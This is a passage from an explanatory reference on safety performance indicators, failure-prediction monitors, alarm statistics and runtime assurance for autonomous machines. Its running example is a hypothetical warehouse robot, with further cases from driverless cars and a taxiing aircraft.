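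A *lagging* SPI counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions. A *leading* SPI is meant to reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, for example by counting missed detections or unexpected activations of a fail-safe. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that UL 4600 does not accept lagging SPIs alone. It also recommends comparing what the leading SPIs predicted with what the lagging ones later recorded. Without that comparison, a leading SPI's link to harm is only a guess. For instance, a count of dropped cartons may have little to do with safety if nearly all of them fall back onto the shelf.

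### Why a quiet indicator proves little

If an SPI breaches its threshold, the claim attached to it is false, but Ratiu and colleagues emphasise that the claim may be false even without a breach. Suppose the warehouse claims that the safety sensor always detects a person at least 3 m from the arm, and staff check this against recordings from an overhead camera. The claim is false if the sensor even once fails to detect someone until they are 2.5 m away. A month without such a late detection does not confirm the claim, because perhaps nobody approached from behind the tall shelves, or the camera could not see them either.

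A dashboard with all green indicators is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it also shows how many times each claim could have failed. "No late detections" is much stronger evidence after 2,000 approaches than after four.

A breach refutes only the claim that the threshold was set for. If the car crosses the 10% trigger for missed pedestrians, that suggests the test results no longer describe its performance on the road, which is reason enough to investigate. It does not show that the car has become unacceptably dangerous, because the trigger is stricter than the safety requirement.

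### Indicators about indicators

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), but the argument for why they keep a system safe often goes unstated. Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers from Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, wrote out that argument, looked for ways to defeat it, and found 11 objections. Some are that a safety case for a driverless car is too large for engineers to attach an SPI to every claim, and that the world may be too varied for any set of SPIs to catch enough failures. Others are that a leading indicator may give too little warning, that engineers may not find the cause soon enough, and that a restriction may come too late or be too weak.

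Their answer is a set of eight *meta-SPIs*, which are indicators of whether the SPIs themselves are working. These include:

- a loss occurs, but no SPI lower in the safety case was in breach beforehand;
- an SPI breaches its threshold again before the engineers have finished analysing the previous breach;
- the engineers cannot find a cause for a breach;
- the same SPI keeps breaching after the response that should have fixed it.

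The second is the easiest to copy. If the warehouse's braking tests show a slow result every day and its engineer needs three days to investigate each one, the backlog is itself a reason to restrict the robot immediately. The first is less satisfactory because it triggers only after somebody has suffered a loss. Ratiu and colleagues describe the set as incomplete and have not yet validated it, so it gives only an outline of an answer to the objections.

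A later method begins at an earlier step, choosing the safety performance indicators (SPIs). In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) use Dempster–Shafer theory to represent how much of the evidence supports a claim, how much opposes it and how much is undecided. They then look for defeaters and define SPIs from them. They demonstrate the method on a driving system for construction zones.

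### What a machine can detect for itself

Some conditions change too quickly for a weekly report, so the machine has to check them while it works. The simplest check is whether the machine is still inside its ODD. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes *runtime admission*, in which the system checks the task, configuration, surroundings, permissions and available safeguards before it starts, then allows, restricts or denies the task, or refers it to a person. The checks have to continue during the task because a person may approach after the arm has begun to move. Such checks work well for conditions that somebody has quantified and fitted a sensor to measure, such as the light at the shelf.

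Other changes are hard to list in advance. For these, a detector for unfamiliar inputs compares current camera images with images from successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) does this with two neural networks. The first has random, fixed settings, and the second is trained to copy the first's outputs on images from successful runs. The second network copies accurately on familiar images and poorly on unfamiliar ones, so the difference between their outputs serves as a score for how unusual the scene is. But an unusual scene may be harmless, as when a new poster on the warehouse wall could raise the score without affecting the robot's picks.

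Machines can also check whether their components are working. A lidar that has stopped sending data is easy to notice, but a camera that has shifted by a few degrees still sends normal-looking images. To find that fault, the machine has to compare the images with something independent, such as a painted mark whose position the engineers know.

### Predicting that a task will fail

The most ambitious onboard monitors are designed to predict when the robot is about to fail at its task. FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, adds a second signal to the unfamiliarity score. It has the robot's model generate a batch of possible movements for the same camera view and measures the model's uncertainty among them. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores stay high over a short period, which should prevent alarms about harmless novelties. It needs no examples of failure, because the researchers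 set its thresholds from a small number of successful runs. They found it more accurate and faster than the comparison methods in five simulated and real settings.

An audit in November 2026 compared FIPER with a clock. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, reran FIPER's published code and got accuracy close to the original results. They then replaced the detector with a counter that used no sensors and raised an alarm when a run had lasted longer than successful runs normally do. On one task, PushT, the results were:

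| | FIPER | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm | 98.3% | 100% |
| Successful runs with a false alarm | 55.9% | 5.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71.2% | 97.1% |
| Time-weighted accuracy | 55.4% | 52.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. The clock scores well on this measure because successful runs stop when the robot finishes, while every failed run in this test continued to the limit of 38 steps. A late enough alarm will therefore sound almost only in failed runs. The clock matched or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks, but it never did significantly better on time-weighted accuracy, which gives less credit for late alarms.

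To confirm the explanation, Li and colleagues ran 816 new episodes with another robot model and changed only the rule for when an episode stops. The timer's balanced accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 96.5%. They concluded that no one has yet shown that these monitors give useful warning of a failure's onset, or that acting on the warnings helps. A buyer should ask how much better a monitor is than a timer. A timer is still worth installing, because a pick that has taken twice as long as usual should be checked.

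*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), another November study, tested a monitor on a physical robot that had to place a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. The method breaks down the activity inside the robot's neural network into features with checkable meanings, such as "the gripper will close next". The monitor raises an alarm when the pattern of features departs from that of successful attempts. Each attempt was checked by a monitor trained on all the others. The best version caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Half of its warnings came at least two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

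The operator usually stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so a typical alarm came at roughly the moment of failure. The samples are also very small. At 95% confidence, 8 detections out of 11 are compatible with a true detection rate from 39% to 94%, and one false alarm in 8 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 53%. The study's main monitors did not clearly beat chance on the physical robot. The evidence was better in simulation, where alarms came 10 to 28 steps after the failure began, compared with 49 to 158 steps for a timer.

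Even if the stove results were exact, they would cause trouble in the warehouse. Of 5,000 picks a day, about 100 fail and 4,900 succeed. The monitor would raise

100 × 8/11 ≈ 73 correct alarms

4,900 × 1/8 ≈ 613 false alarms

so only about one alarm in nine would be real. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable in a laboratory can be far too high for a machine that nearly always succeeds.

Designers can also accept lower accuracy to get earlier alarms. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes its next planned movement, and raises an alarm if either the present or predicted scene resembles a failure. On ten simulated tasks with the OpenVLA model, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 81% for FIPER. But on average, ReAP's alarms came 33% of the way through a failed run and FIPER's came 81% of the way through, with each missed failure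 counted as 100%. If the attendant needs several seconds to respond, the earlier alarm could matter more than the four percentage points of accuracy.

The labels used to train a detector also affect when it raises an alarm. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) observes that many detectors learn from labels for whole runs, so the normal start of a failed run counts as failure too. This can make the alarm too early or too late. The paper proposes labelling individual moments instead, but only in the runs where the detector is least certain, because labelling every moment takes a lot of work.

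All these detectors check for failure to complete the task, so they aren't designed to raise an alarm when the task is completed unsafely. For the warehouse robot, such a monitor might reduce the number of cartons left for people to move, but it could not replace the circuit that cuts the arm's power.

### The warehouse robot's monitoring table

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends specifying five things for every monitored condition: the assumption or constraint, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. With invented figures, the main entries for the warehouse robot could be:

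| Assumption or constraint | Signal and update rate | Threshold | Response and deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles stay locked while the arm has power | Gate switches, continuously | Any gate open | Cut power; arm still within 1.8 seconds | Automatic; attendant resets after checking the aisle |
| Brakes are no more worn than in the tests | Braking test with a 10 kg carton, daily | Over 0.45 seconds, or no test that day | Keep the arm switched off from the start of the shift | Maintenance engineer |
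| Configuration is the one in the trials | Software, firmware and model versions and camera settings, at every start | Any difference from the record | Refuse to start | Site safety engineer |
| Camera images resemble those in the trials | Image brightness, before every pick | Outside the recorded range | Pause before the next pick | Shift supervisor |
| Cartons are of a permitted type and weight | Stock record, at every order | Over 10 kg, or a type not on the list | Send the order to a person before the robot receives it | Automatic; stock manager corrects the record |
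| Safe success is at least 97% | Failed picks, daily | More than 25 per 1,000 | Review the logs within one working day | Site safety engineer |
| Orders are similar to those in the trials | Share of cartons over 7 kg, weekly | More than 15% | Reassess the success rate within a week | Operations manager |

The deadline in the first row comes from distance. Suppose the nearest gate is 5 m from the arm. If someone comes through it at 1.6 metres per second and the arm swings 0.6 m towards them, they will be within 1.5 m of it after

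(5 − 0.6 − 1.5) ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.8 seconds

Braking takes up to 0.5 seconds of that. Sending a signal over the wireless network to a server and back might use up the rest, so the switches have to cut the power directly. A slow review is acceptable for the mix of orders because a gradual change mainly means more cartons for people to move.

The table has no row for walking speed, although the argument about people walking in depends on it. While the aisles are locked, the gates protect people whether they walk or run towards the arm, as long as the 1.8-second deadline holds. But a run at 3 metres per second would cut the deadline to about one second, so the engineers should also test the switches against that shorter time. If the director opens the aisles, the operator will need to measure how fast people approach.

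Several small changes can also show that safety margins are shrinking before any single reading crosses a threshold. The survey's list includes repeated replanning, longer tasks, declining grasp quality and more frequent interventions by people. A rise in grip attempts revealed the glossy cartons, so the operator should count attempts as well as failed picks.

### When the monitor fails

A monitor, whether a piece of equipment or a routine, can fail while the robot is working normally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* mentions incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service and too many alerts. It recommends that designers specify what happens in each case and keep local protection working when a central or remote service fails.

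For the gates, the dangerous fault is a switch stuck in the "closed" position. Engineers can wire the circuit so that a broken wire has the same effect as an open gate, but a jammed switch needs a different check, such as opening every gate at the start of the shift to see whether the power goes off. Stale information is a bigger risk for the braking test, because a screen could keep showing last month's good result if nobody does the test. The table therefore treats a missing test the same way as a slow one.

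If the camera's exposure has reset to automatic, a brightness reading can be correct and still miss a darker aisle, so the table also includes the camera settings. Similarly, a detector for unfamiliar images depends on the successful runs engineers used to set its threshold. *Foresight* (2026), another study of failure detection, warns that guarantees about false alarms hold only if those runs match the conditions in service. The changes a monitor should catch can therefore also make its threshold unreliable.

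Monitoring also depends on people to respond to alarms and report near misses. An attendant who gets hundreds of false alarms a day will soon start dismissing them without looking. Staff may stop reporting near misses if each report takes half an hour of paperwork, and the count will then fall even if the robot is no safer. The site safety engineer can check for unreported near misses by comparing a sample of the video recordings with the reports.

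## When does a measurement show that a claim no longer holds?

Even a monitor that works perfectly gives readings that vary by chance. If the warehouse robot fails on 2% of its 5,000 daily picks, staff will find about 100 cartons left on the shelves on an average day, but the count might be 90 one day and 112 the next. Someone has to decide how high the count must go before it is evidence against the claim.

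A decision about whether a claim still holds can be wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the alarm sounds although the claim still holds, and the operator restricts the robot unnecessarily. In a *missed lapse*, the claim has stopped holding but no alarm sounds, and the robot keeps operating unrestricted. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed lapses more common. To reduce both, the operator has to collect more data or measure something more informative.

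A monitor can raise false alarms or miss failures, and its designers may offer a guarantee against only one of these errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates its monitor to limit how often it raises false alarms, but explains that this does not guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet any limit on false alarms, so a buyer should ask for both error rates.

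A threshold also means little without its *exposure*, the number of picks, hours or miles it covers. A limit of four violations would be much stricter over a year than over an hour. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) therefore includes exposure in an indicator's definition, along with the metric and threshold.

### A safeguard on a taxiing aircraft

Their example, with illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that taxis by itself on a wet runway at dusk. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and the aircraft must not run off the side of the runway. One of several safeguards disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because something obscures the runway markings. This safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75.

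Suppose the operators then want to clear the runway faster, so they let the network stay in control for longer before the safeguard acts. Over the next 10 taxi operations, it fails 4 times by the original standard. Denney and Pai use Bayesian inference with the tests as the prior, which here amounts to adding the two records together:

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) = 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.714

Putting the new estimate into a model of how such failures lead to an accident raises the estimated probability of leaving the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations, a factor of 1.49. Both values are in the "low" risk category because each category covers a wide range, so an airport that watched only the category would see no change.

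The safeguard accounts for less than half of that rise, since its estimated failure rate went from 0.25 to 0.286, a factor of 1.14. Most of the rest comes from the estimated frequency of obscured markings, which rose from 5% to 6.7% because the example counts the markings as obscured in the four operations where the safeguard failed. If the six successes were also responses to obscured markings, the example should count ten such operations, and the estimated accident risk would roughly double.

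The 0.714 figure also combines tests from before the operators changed the safeguard with operations from after the change. The ten operations alone give 0.6. However, ten is a small sample, and a safeguard with a reliability of exactly 0.75 would fail four or more times in ten operations about 22% of the time. The data justify a closer look, but they don't show that the safeguard has become worse.

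### Practical drift

The operators in this example relaxed one precaution to save time, without meaning to make taxiing more dangerous, and nothing bad happened. *Practical drift* is the gradual loss of safety margin through a series of such trade-offs, until a system that appears safe is running at a higher risk than anyone approved. Denney and Pai compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but generally raises the risk.

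In the next step of the example, the operators also let the aircraft stray further from the centreline before emergency braking begins. The estimated risk reaches about 24 per 100,000 operations, 15 times the approved level. This risk exceeds the safety target even if no aircraft has left the runway yet.

They keep counting failures against the original requirement after the operators have relaxed it, so that the drift is visible. If someone redefined "failure" to match the new practice, some of the four failures could disappear from the record. They also recommend tracking the ratio of current to approved risk, because a steady rise may be apparent before the category changes.

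In the warehouse, the attendant is supposed to stay within 20 m of the robot. During a busy week, the supervisor might let the attendant pack orders 30 m away, and later 40 m away. The log should record both as breaches of the 20 m rule, even if everyone on the shift has come to regard 40 m as normal. A supplier's switch to glossy cartons is a different problem because it changes the robot's surroundings rather than how people operate the robot.

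### Testing the alarm itself

For the aircraft's safeguard, Denney and Pai propose an indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 operations. They get it by adding one standard deviation to the estimated reliability, which gives 0.825, or about 8 successes in 10. Meeting such a strict standard is good evidence that the safeguard works, but failing to meet it is poor evidence that anything has changed:

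| True reliability | Chance of 3 or more failures in 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.75, as in the tests | 47% |
| 0.6 | 83% |

Both percentages are this reference's own calculations from the binomial distribution and do not appear in the paper. The indicator would be in breach almost half the time even if the safeguard had not changed, and it would miss a serious decline about one time in six.

Monitoring more operations makes false alarms less likely and detection of a real decline more likely. Suppose the alarm sounds at 33 or more failures in 100 operations. A safeguard with a reliability of 0.75 would trigger it about 5% of the time, and one that had fallen to 0.6 about 94%. But the aircraft has to complete all 100 operations before the result is known.

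### Repeated looks

Frequent checks bring the answer sooner but give chance more opportunities to cause an alarm. Suppose the warehouse robot's true violation rate is 0.1% of picks, the highest that its trial criterion allows. Staff would investigate every violation anyway, but they also want to know whether the rate has gone above the limit. If an alarm sounds at 4 violations in 1,000 picks, it will be false about 1.9% of the time. The robot completes five such windows a day, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is

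1 − (1 − 0.019)⁵ ≈ 9%

and over a 30-day month it is about 94%.

Running several monitors also makes a false rejection more likely. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false rejection, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the ten tests, but this makes each test less sensitive.

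A *sequential test* allows for repeated looking from the start. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one as a bet against the claim. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each pick that the violation rate is above the limit. After *t* picks, the gambler has

*M*ₜ = [1 + λ(*z*₁ − ε)] × [1 + λ(*z*₂ − ε)] × … × [1 + λ(*z*ₜ − ε)]

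where *z* is 1 for a pick with a violation and 0 for any other, ε is the permitted rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The alarm sounds when *M* reaches 1/δ. If the claim holds, no way of betting can be expected to make money, and the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. That remains true even if someone looks after every pick.

With ε = 0.001 and λ = 2, each violation almost triples the gambler's money, and each clean pick reduces it by 0.2%. For δ = 5%, the alarm level is 20. Four violations in the first 1,000 picks bring the total to 11, which is below the alarm level, but five bring it to 33. If the true rate had tripled to 0.3% before the test began, the total would typically reach 20 after about 2,300 picks, or half a day.

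In experiments, Timans and colleagues compared this kind of test with a running average of the errors. The average raised too many false alarms. The sequential test kept them within the limit but took longer to detect a real change. Detection is slower still when the change comes late. After 5,000 picks without a violation, the gambler would have less than 0.0001 left and would need many violations to get back to 1.

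A common remedy is to top the gambler's total back up to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this weakens the guarantee. Cao (2026) proves in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* that, with an alarm level of *A*, the chance of a false alarm within *m* picks is at most *m* ÷ *A*. To keep that chance to at most 5% over a month of 150,000 picks, the operator would have to set *A* at 3 million. A tripled rate would then take up to two and a half days to detect on average, whenever the increase began.

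### How large a change can a count reveal?

Small changes take much longer to detect. If staff expect *N* events, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √*N*, and a 10% rise adds 0.1*N*. To keep false alarms to 5%, the threshold has to be 1.64√*N* above the expected count. To catch the rise 80% of the time, the new average has to be another 0.84√*N* above the threshold. This requires

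0.1*N* = (1.64 + 0.84)√*N*

*N* = (2.48 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 600

The same reasoning gives about 30 expected events for a 50% rise and about 10 for a doubling. For the warehouse robot, the waiting times are:

| Rise to detect | Failed picks (100 a day) | Violations (5 a day) | Violations (one a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 days | 4 months | 600 years |
| 50% | Under a day | 6 days | 30 years |
| 100% | Under a day | 2 days | 10 years |

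The same arithmetic applies to a driverless fleet whose trigger is 10% more missed pedestrians than in testing. If the test rate was 20 misses per 1,000 miles, the fleet would need to drive about 30,000 miles to detect a 10% rise reliably. Over 1,000 miles, it would record 23 or more misses about 28% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed.

These figures assume that the original rate is known exactly. The warehouse trials recorded 60 failed picks in 3,000, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5% to 2.6%. A later rate of 2.2% therefore doesn't show that the robot has become worse. Comparing the count with the fixed limit of 3% is more useful, because the limit has no sampling error.

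With enough data, a test can detect differences too small to matter. After a year, the operator could distinguish a failure rate of 2.05% from one of 2%, a difference of only two or three cartons a day. Valentin recommends setting a tolerance for such differences, and using a one-sided test where only errors in one direction are dangerous.

### When the harm is too rare to count

Operators can't wait ten years to learn that the yearly violation rate has doubled, and serious injuries should be rarer still. They have to rely on leading SPIs, which count *precursors*, the more frequent events that tend to come before harm. Laxman and colleagues suggest attaching these SPIs to sufficiently detailed sub-claims.

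One way to set limits for these measurements is to use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard. In *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, Jaradat and Punnekkat apply this method to automated guided vehicles, which carry goods around factories. They calculate the maximum failure rate for each critical component that would keep the whole vehicle within its limit, then compare it with the failures observed in service. If a component exceeds its maximum, engineers can follow a link to the part of the safety argument that depends on it.

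The method works only for components that fail often enough for their failures to be counted. One example assumes 4 × 10⁻¹³ dangerous failures per hour for a control system and allows up to 3.41 × 10⁻¹². Even at that maximum, a million vehicles running continuously would together have one such failure about every 33 years. The calculation also varies only one component at a time, so small increases in several components' failure rates could together exceed the vehicle's limit even if each component stayed within its own.

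Hard braking is a precursor to road crashes and happens much more often than they do. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and several universities, compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with police-reported crashes in Virginia and California. About 18 times as many stretches of road had hard braking as had crashes. At one California freeway junction with more than 80 crashes in ten years, the rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

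The study cites two tests for a precursor: it should have similar causes to the harm and be strongly correlated with it. The study's own analysis covers the correlation, which was positive in both states after adjustment for road type and other features, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, twice as much hard braking was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A company that set its threshold with Virginia's data could badly misjudge the crash risk associated with the same amount of hard braking in California.

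Roads with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes per mile than roads with the lowest nonzero braking rates, because many of them had too little traffic for any to be recorded. The braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from several earlier years, so the study cannot show that a sudden increase in braking predicts a crash soon afterwards.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on crash prediction, argues that near-miss measures can rank encounters by severity but are unreliable for estimating absolute risk. One such measure is the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course. Many encounters end safely even when this time falls below 1.5 seconds.

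A precursor can stop predicting harm even after years of predicting it well. Suppose the warehouse counts how often the safety sensor slows the arm because someone is near. If a dirty lens makes the sensor miss people, the count falls and the robot looks safer although it has become more dangerous. If the vendor earns a bonus for fewer emergency stops, its engineers may make the robot less likely to stop. The operator should compare the count with the overhead recordings, and repeat the comparison after any change to the robot or the way people use it.

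### Monitoring before the true answer is known

Warehouse staff can tell within a minute whether a carton has reached the conveyor, but they can't tell whether the sensor detected a person too late until someone reviews the recording. In machine learning, such a verified answer is called a *label*, and labels can be slow and expensive to get. Inputs, such as camera images, are easier to monitor because they are available immediately, but they don't include the verified answer.

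Cao shows why measuring inputs alone is not enough to tell whether a claim about a model's accuracy still holds. A model trained on Californian census data to predict income had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs from Washington DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An alarm based on the size of the change in inputs would have treated the two places alike.

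Cao therefore uses the inputs only to decide when to collect labels, and bases the alarm on the labels. Suppose staff normally review one pick in 100. If the sensor deteriorates just after a review, the next 99 picks go unreviewed. A change in the images can prompt staff to start reviewing every pick immediately. In the income experiments with the smallest label budget, this approach detected harmful changes about 12 times faster than the best of three methods that ignored the inputs.

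When errors increased but the inputs stayed the same, the method raised no alarm within 200,000 rounds in 458 of 500 runs. Adding some regular checks reduced that number to 4. In DC, where the change was harmless, the method still requested more than 99% of the labels.

Another approach is to have a second model supply provisional labels and use a few real ones to correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested this with one real label for every 15 provisional ones. As images became noisier, an image classifier passed its permitted error level at step 600. The alarms came at these times:

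| Monitor | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Real labels only | About step 800 |
| Real and provisional labels | About step 760 |
| No real labels | None during the test |

The monitor without real labels comes from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), a paper on models that keep adapting after deployment. The monitor's limit on false alarms depends on assumptions about the model that are hard to check. A few real labels make those assumptions unnecessary. However, the gain from the provisional labels was modest, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which would be high for a safety monitor.

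Labels also help to find the cause. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that runs one test on the inputs and another that includes the outcomes. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, for whom the model already predicts well, the monitor can adapt without raising an alarm. If a new microbe makes children sicker, the patients may look the same on arrival but have different outcomes. When only the test that includes outcomes raises an alarm, this therefore suggests that the relationship the model learned no longer holds.

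When a robot finishes a task, the outcome often labels the run as a success or failure without extra annotation. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that predict whether a robot arm will fail, using 434 recorded runs with four models. They measured how often a failed run got a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor left unchanged after training scored 0.62 on its original task but 0.536 after a switch to a new task or model version. Changing the alarm threshold could not fix this because the monitor now ranked runs in nearly random order. Updating the monitor's last layer after each run raised the figure to 0.656.

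That is still a weak predictor, and the researchers tested the monitor on recordings rather than live. The free label records only whether the task succeeded, so it cannot help the monitor recognise tasks completed unsafely.

### The warehouse robot's alarm rules

With error rates added, three of the robot's alarm rules could look like this:

| Measure and exposure | Alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching a lapse |
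|---|---|---|---|
| Failed picks in a day of 5,000 | More than 125 | About two a year, if the true rate is 2% | 98% in one day, if the rate rises to 3% |
| Violations in the first three months | Two or more | 2.6%, if the true rate is one a year | 26%, if the rate is four a year |
| Time for an open gate to stop the arm, at ten openings a day | Any stop slower than 1.8 seconds | None, if the timer is accurate | 95% in a month, if one stop in 100 is slow |

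The rule for failed picks works well because there are so many of them. The rule for violations would miss a rate four times the limit about three-quarters of the time. The gate timings give much earlier warning of one way someone could get hurt, but only if staff record every opening, not just the slow ones.

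## What should the system and its operator do when a claim lapses?

When failed picks set off the warehouse robot's alarm, the site safety engineer has a working day to read the logs. When a gate opens while the arm has power, the arm has 1.8 seconds to come to rest. An operator has to prepare for both, and for slower problems that affect every robot of the same design:

| Time available | Who or what acts | Warehouse example |
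|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Automatic protection on the machine | An open gate cuts power to the arm's motors. |
| Minutes to hours | The attendant, supervisor or site engineer | The supervisor gives the glossy cartons back to human pickers. |
| Days to weeks | The vendor's engineers and whoever maintains the safety case | The vendor finds that brakes are wearing early at several sites and restricts every robot that has them. |

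*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* assigns rapid physical hazards to automatic protection because people react too slowly to many contacts, falls and collisions. People are better at resolving ambiguity and choosing how to recover, and the faster automatic responses give them time to do so.

### The time budget

Detection, decision and action must all finish before the hazard becomes unrecoverable, which happens before the accident itself. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can now prevent the crash. If a vehicle brakes at a constant rate *a*, the highest speed from which it can stop within a distance *d* is

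*v* = √(2*ad*)

Suppose the warehouse robot's base can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If someone is standing 0.25 m in front of it, it must already be moving at no more than 1 metre per second to stop within that distance.

People also move, and the robot takes time to notice them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives a simplified formula for the distance at which a robot must detect someone in order to stop before a collision:

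distance = (*v*ᵣ + *v*ₕ) × *t*(react) + (*v*ᵣ/2 + *v*ₕ) × *t*(stop) + margin

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₕ are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. The second term halves the robot's speed because the robot is slowing down, while the person may keep walking.

Suppose the robot drives to its charger at the end of a shift, with its arm folded and switched off, and crosses a walkway at 1.2 metres per second. Someone walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The sensor and controller take 0.2 seconds to react and the base takes 0.6 seconds to stop. With a margin of 0.3 m for an outstretched hand and errors in locating the person, the distance is

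(1.2 + 1.6) × 0.2 + (0.6 + 1.6) × 0.6 + 0.3 ≈ 2.2 m

If the sensor detects people at 3 m, the robot has 0.8 m to spare. Small changes can use that up:

| Change | Distance needed | Within 3 m? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 m | Yes |
| The stop command goes through a server, adding 0.3 seconds | 3.02 m | **No** |
| The person runs at 3 metres per second | 3.3 m | **No** |
| The person runs, but the base moves at only 0.4 metres per second | 1.6 m | Yes |
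| An attendant presses a stop button after 2 seconds | 7.2 m | **No** |

A speed limit of 0.4 metres per second on walkways therefore protects even people who are running, whom the standard approach speeds do not necessarily cover. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010) left out running, jumping and falling. The 2024 edition replaced it and, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), added a calculation for mobile machines when a person's direction of approach is unknown.

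The delays in the formula must also be worst-case values, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out. A controller that usually reacts in 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5 would fail this test.

### Checking before each task

The robot can avoid some emergencies by not starting the task. In runtime admission, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would have the system check six things before each task:

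- whether the task is one it can do;
- its own configuration and health;
- the surroundings;
- permissions and supervision;
- whether monitoring, protection and a fallback are available;
- whether the evidence for the task is still valid.

An ordinary start-up test checks whether the robot is working, but not whether the evidence for the claim is current. If nobody has done today's braking test, the arm may still work perfectly, but the evidence that it can stop in time is out of date.

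For the warehouse robot, the four possible answers might be:

- **Allow:** the order is for a sealed 6 kg carton on a middle shelf, and every check passes.
- **Restrict:** the robot has to cross a walkway, so it may move at no more than 0.4 metres per second.
- **Deny:** the order is for an open crate, or the braking test is missing.
- **Escalate:** the stock record gives no weight for a carton, so the robot asks the attendant.

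Escalation can supply a missing fact or permission, but not missing evidence. The attendant can weigh the carton and find that it is within the limit, but neither the attendant nor the supervisor can approve an open crate, because nobody has tested the robot with one.

### A simpler controller in reserve

Conditions can change after the robot starts. In *runtime assurance*, a monitor watches a complex controller and hands control to a simpler, trusted one before the system reaches a state it cannot recover from. For a learned controller, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting what the controller may do rather than fully verifying it.

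The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the case to introduce the method.

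The best-known design, the *Simplex architecture*, has a complex controller, a safety controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller while the system is still in a recoverable state. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one time step, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller region.

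In the warehouse, a neural network could steer the arm while a short, thoroughly tested program stands ready to bring it to rest. This arrangement depends on several assumptions:

- **The trusted parts work.** According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on one computer and it crashes, the protection fails too.
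- **The engineers know which states are recoverable.** *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies this as a limit on any switching rule. If the engineers overestimate the brakes, the switch comes too late.
- **The monitor has correct information.** Hobbs and colleagues note that a navigation fault must not lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

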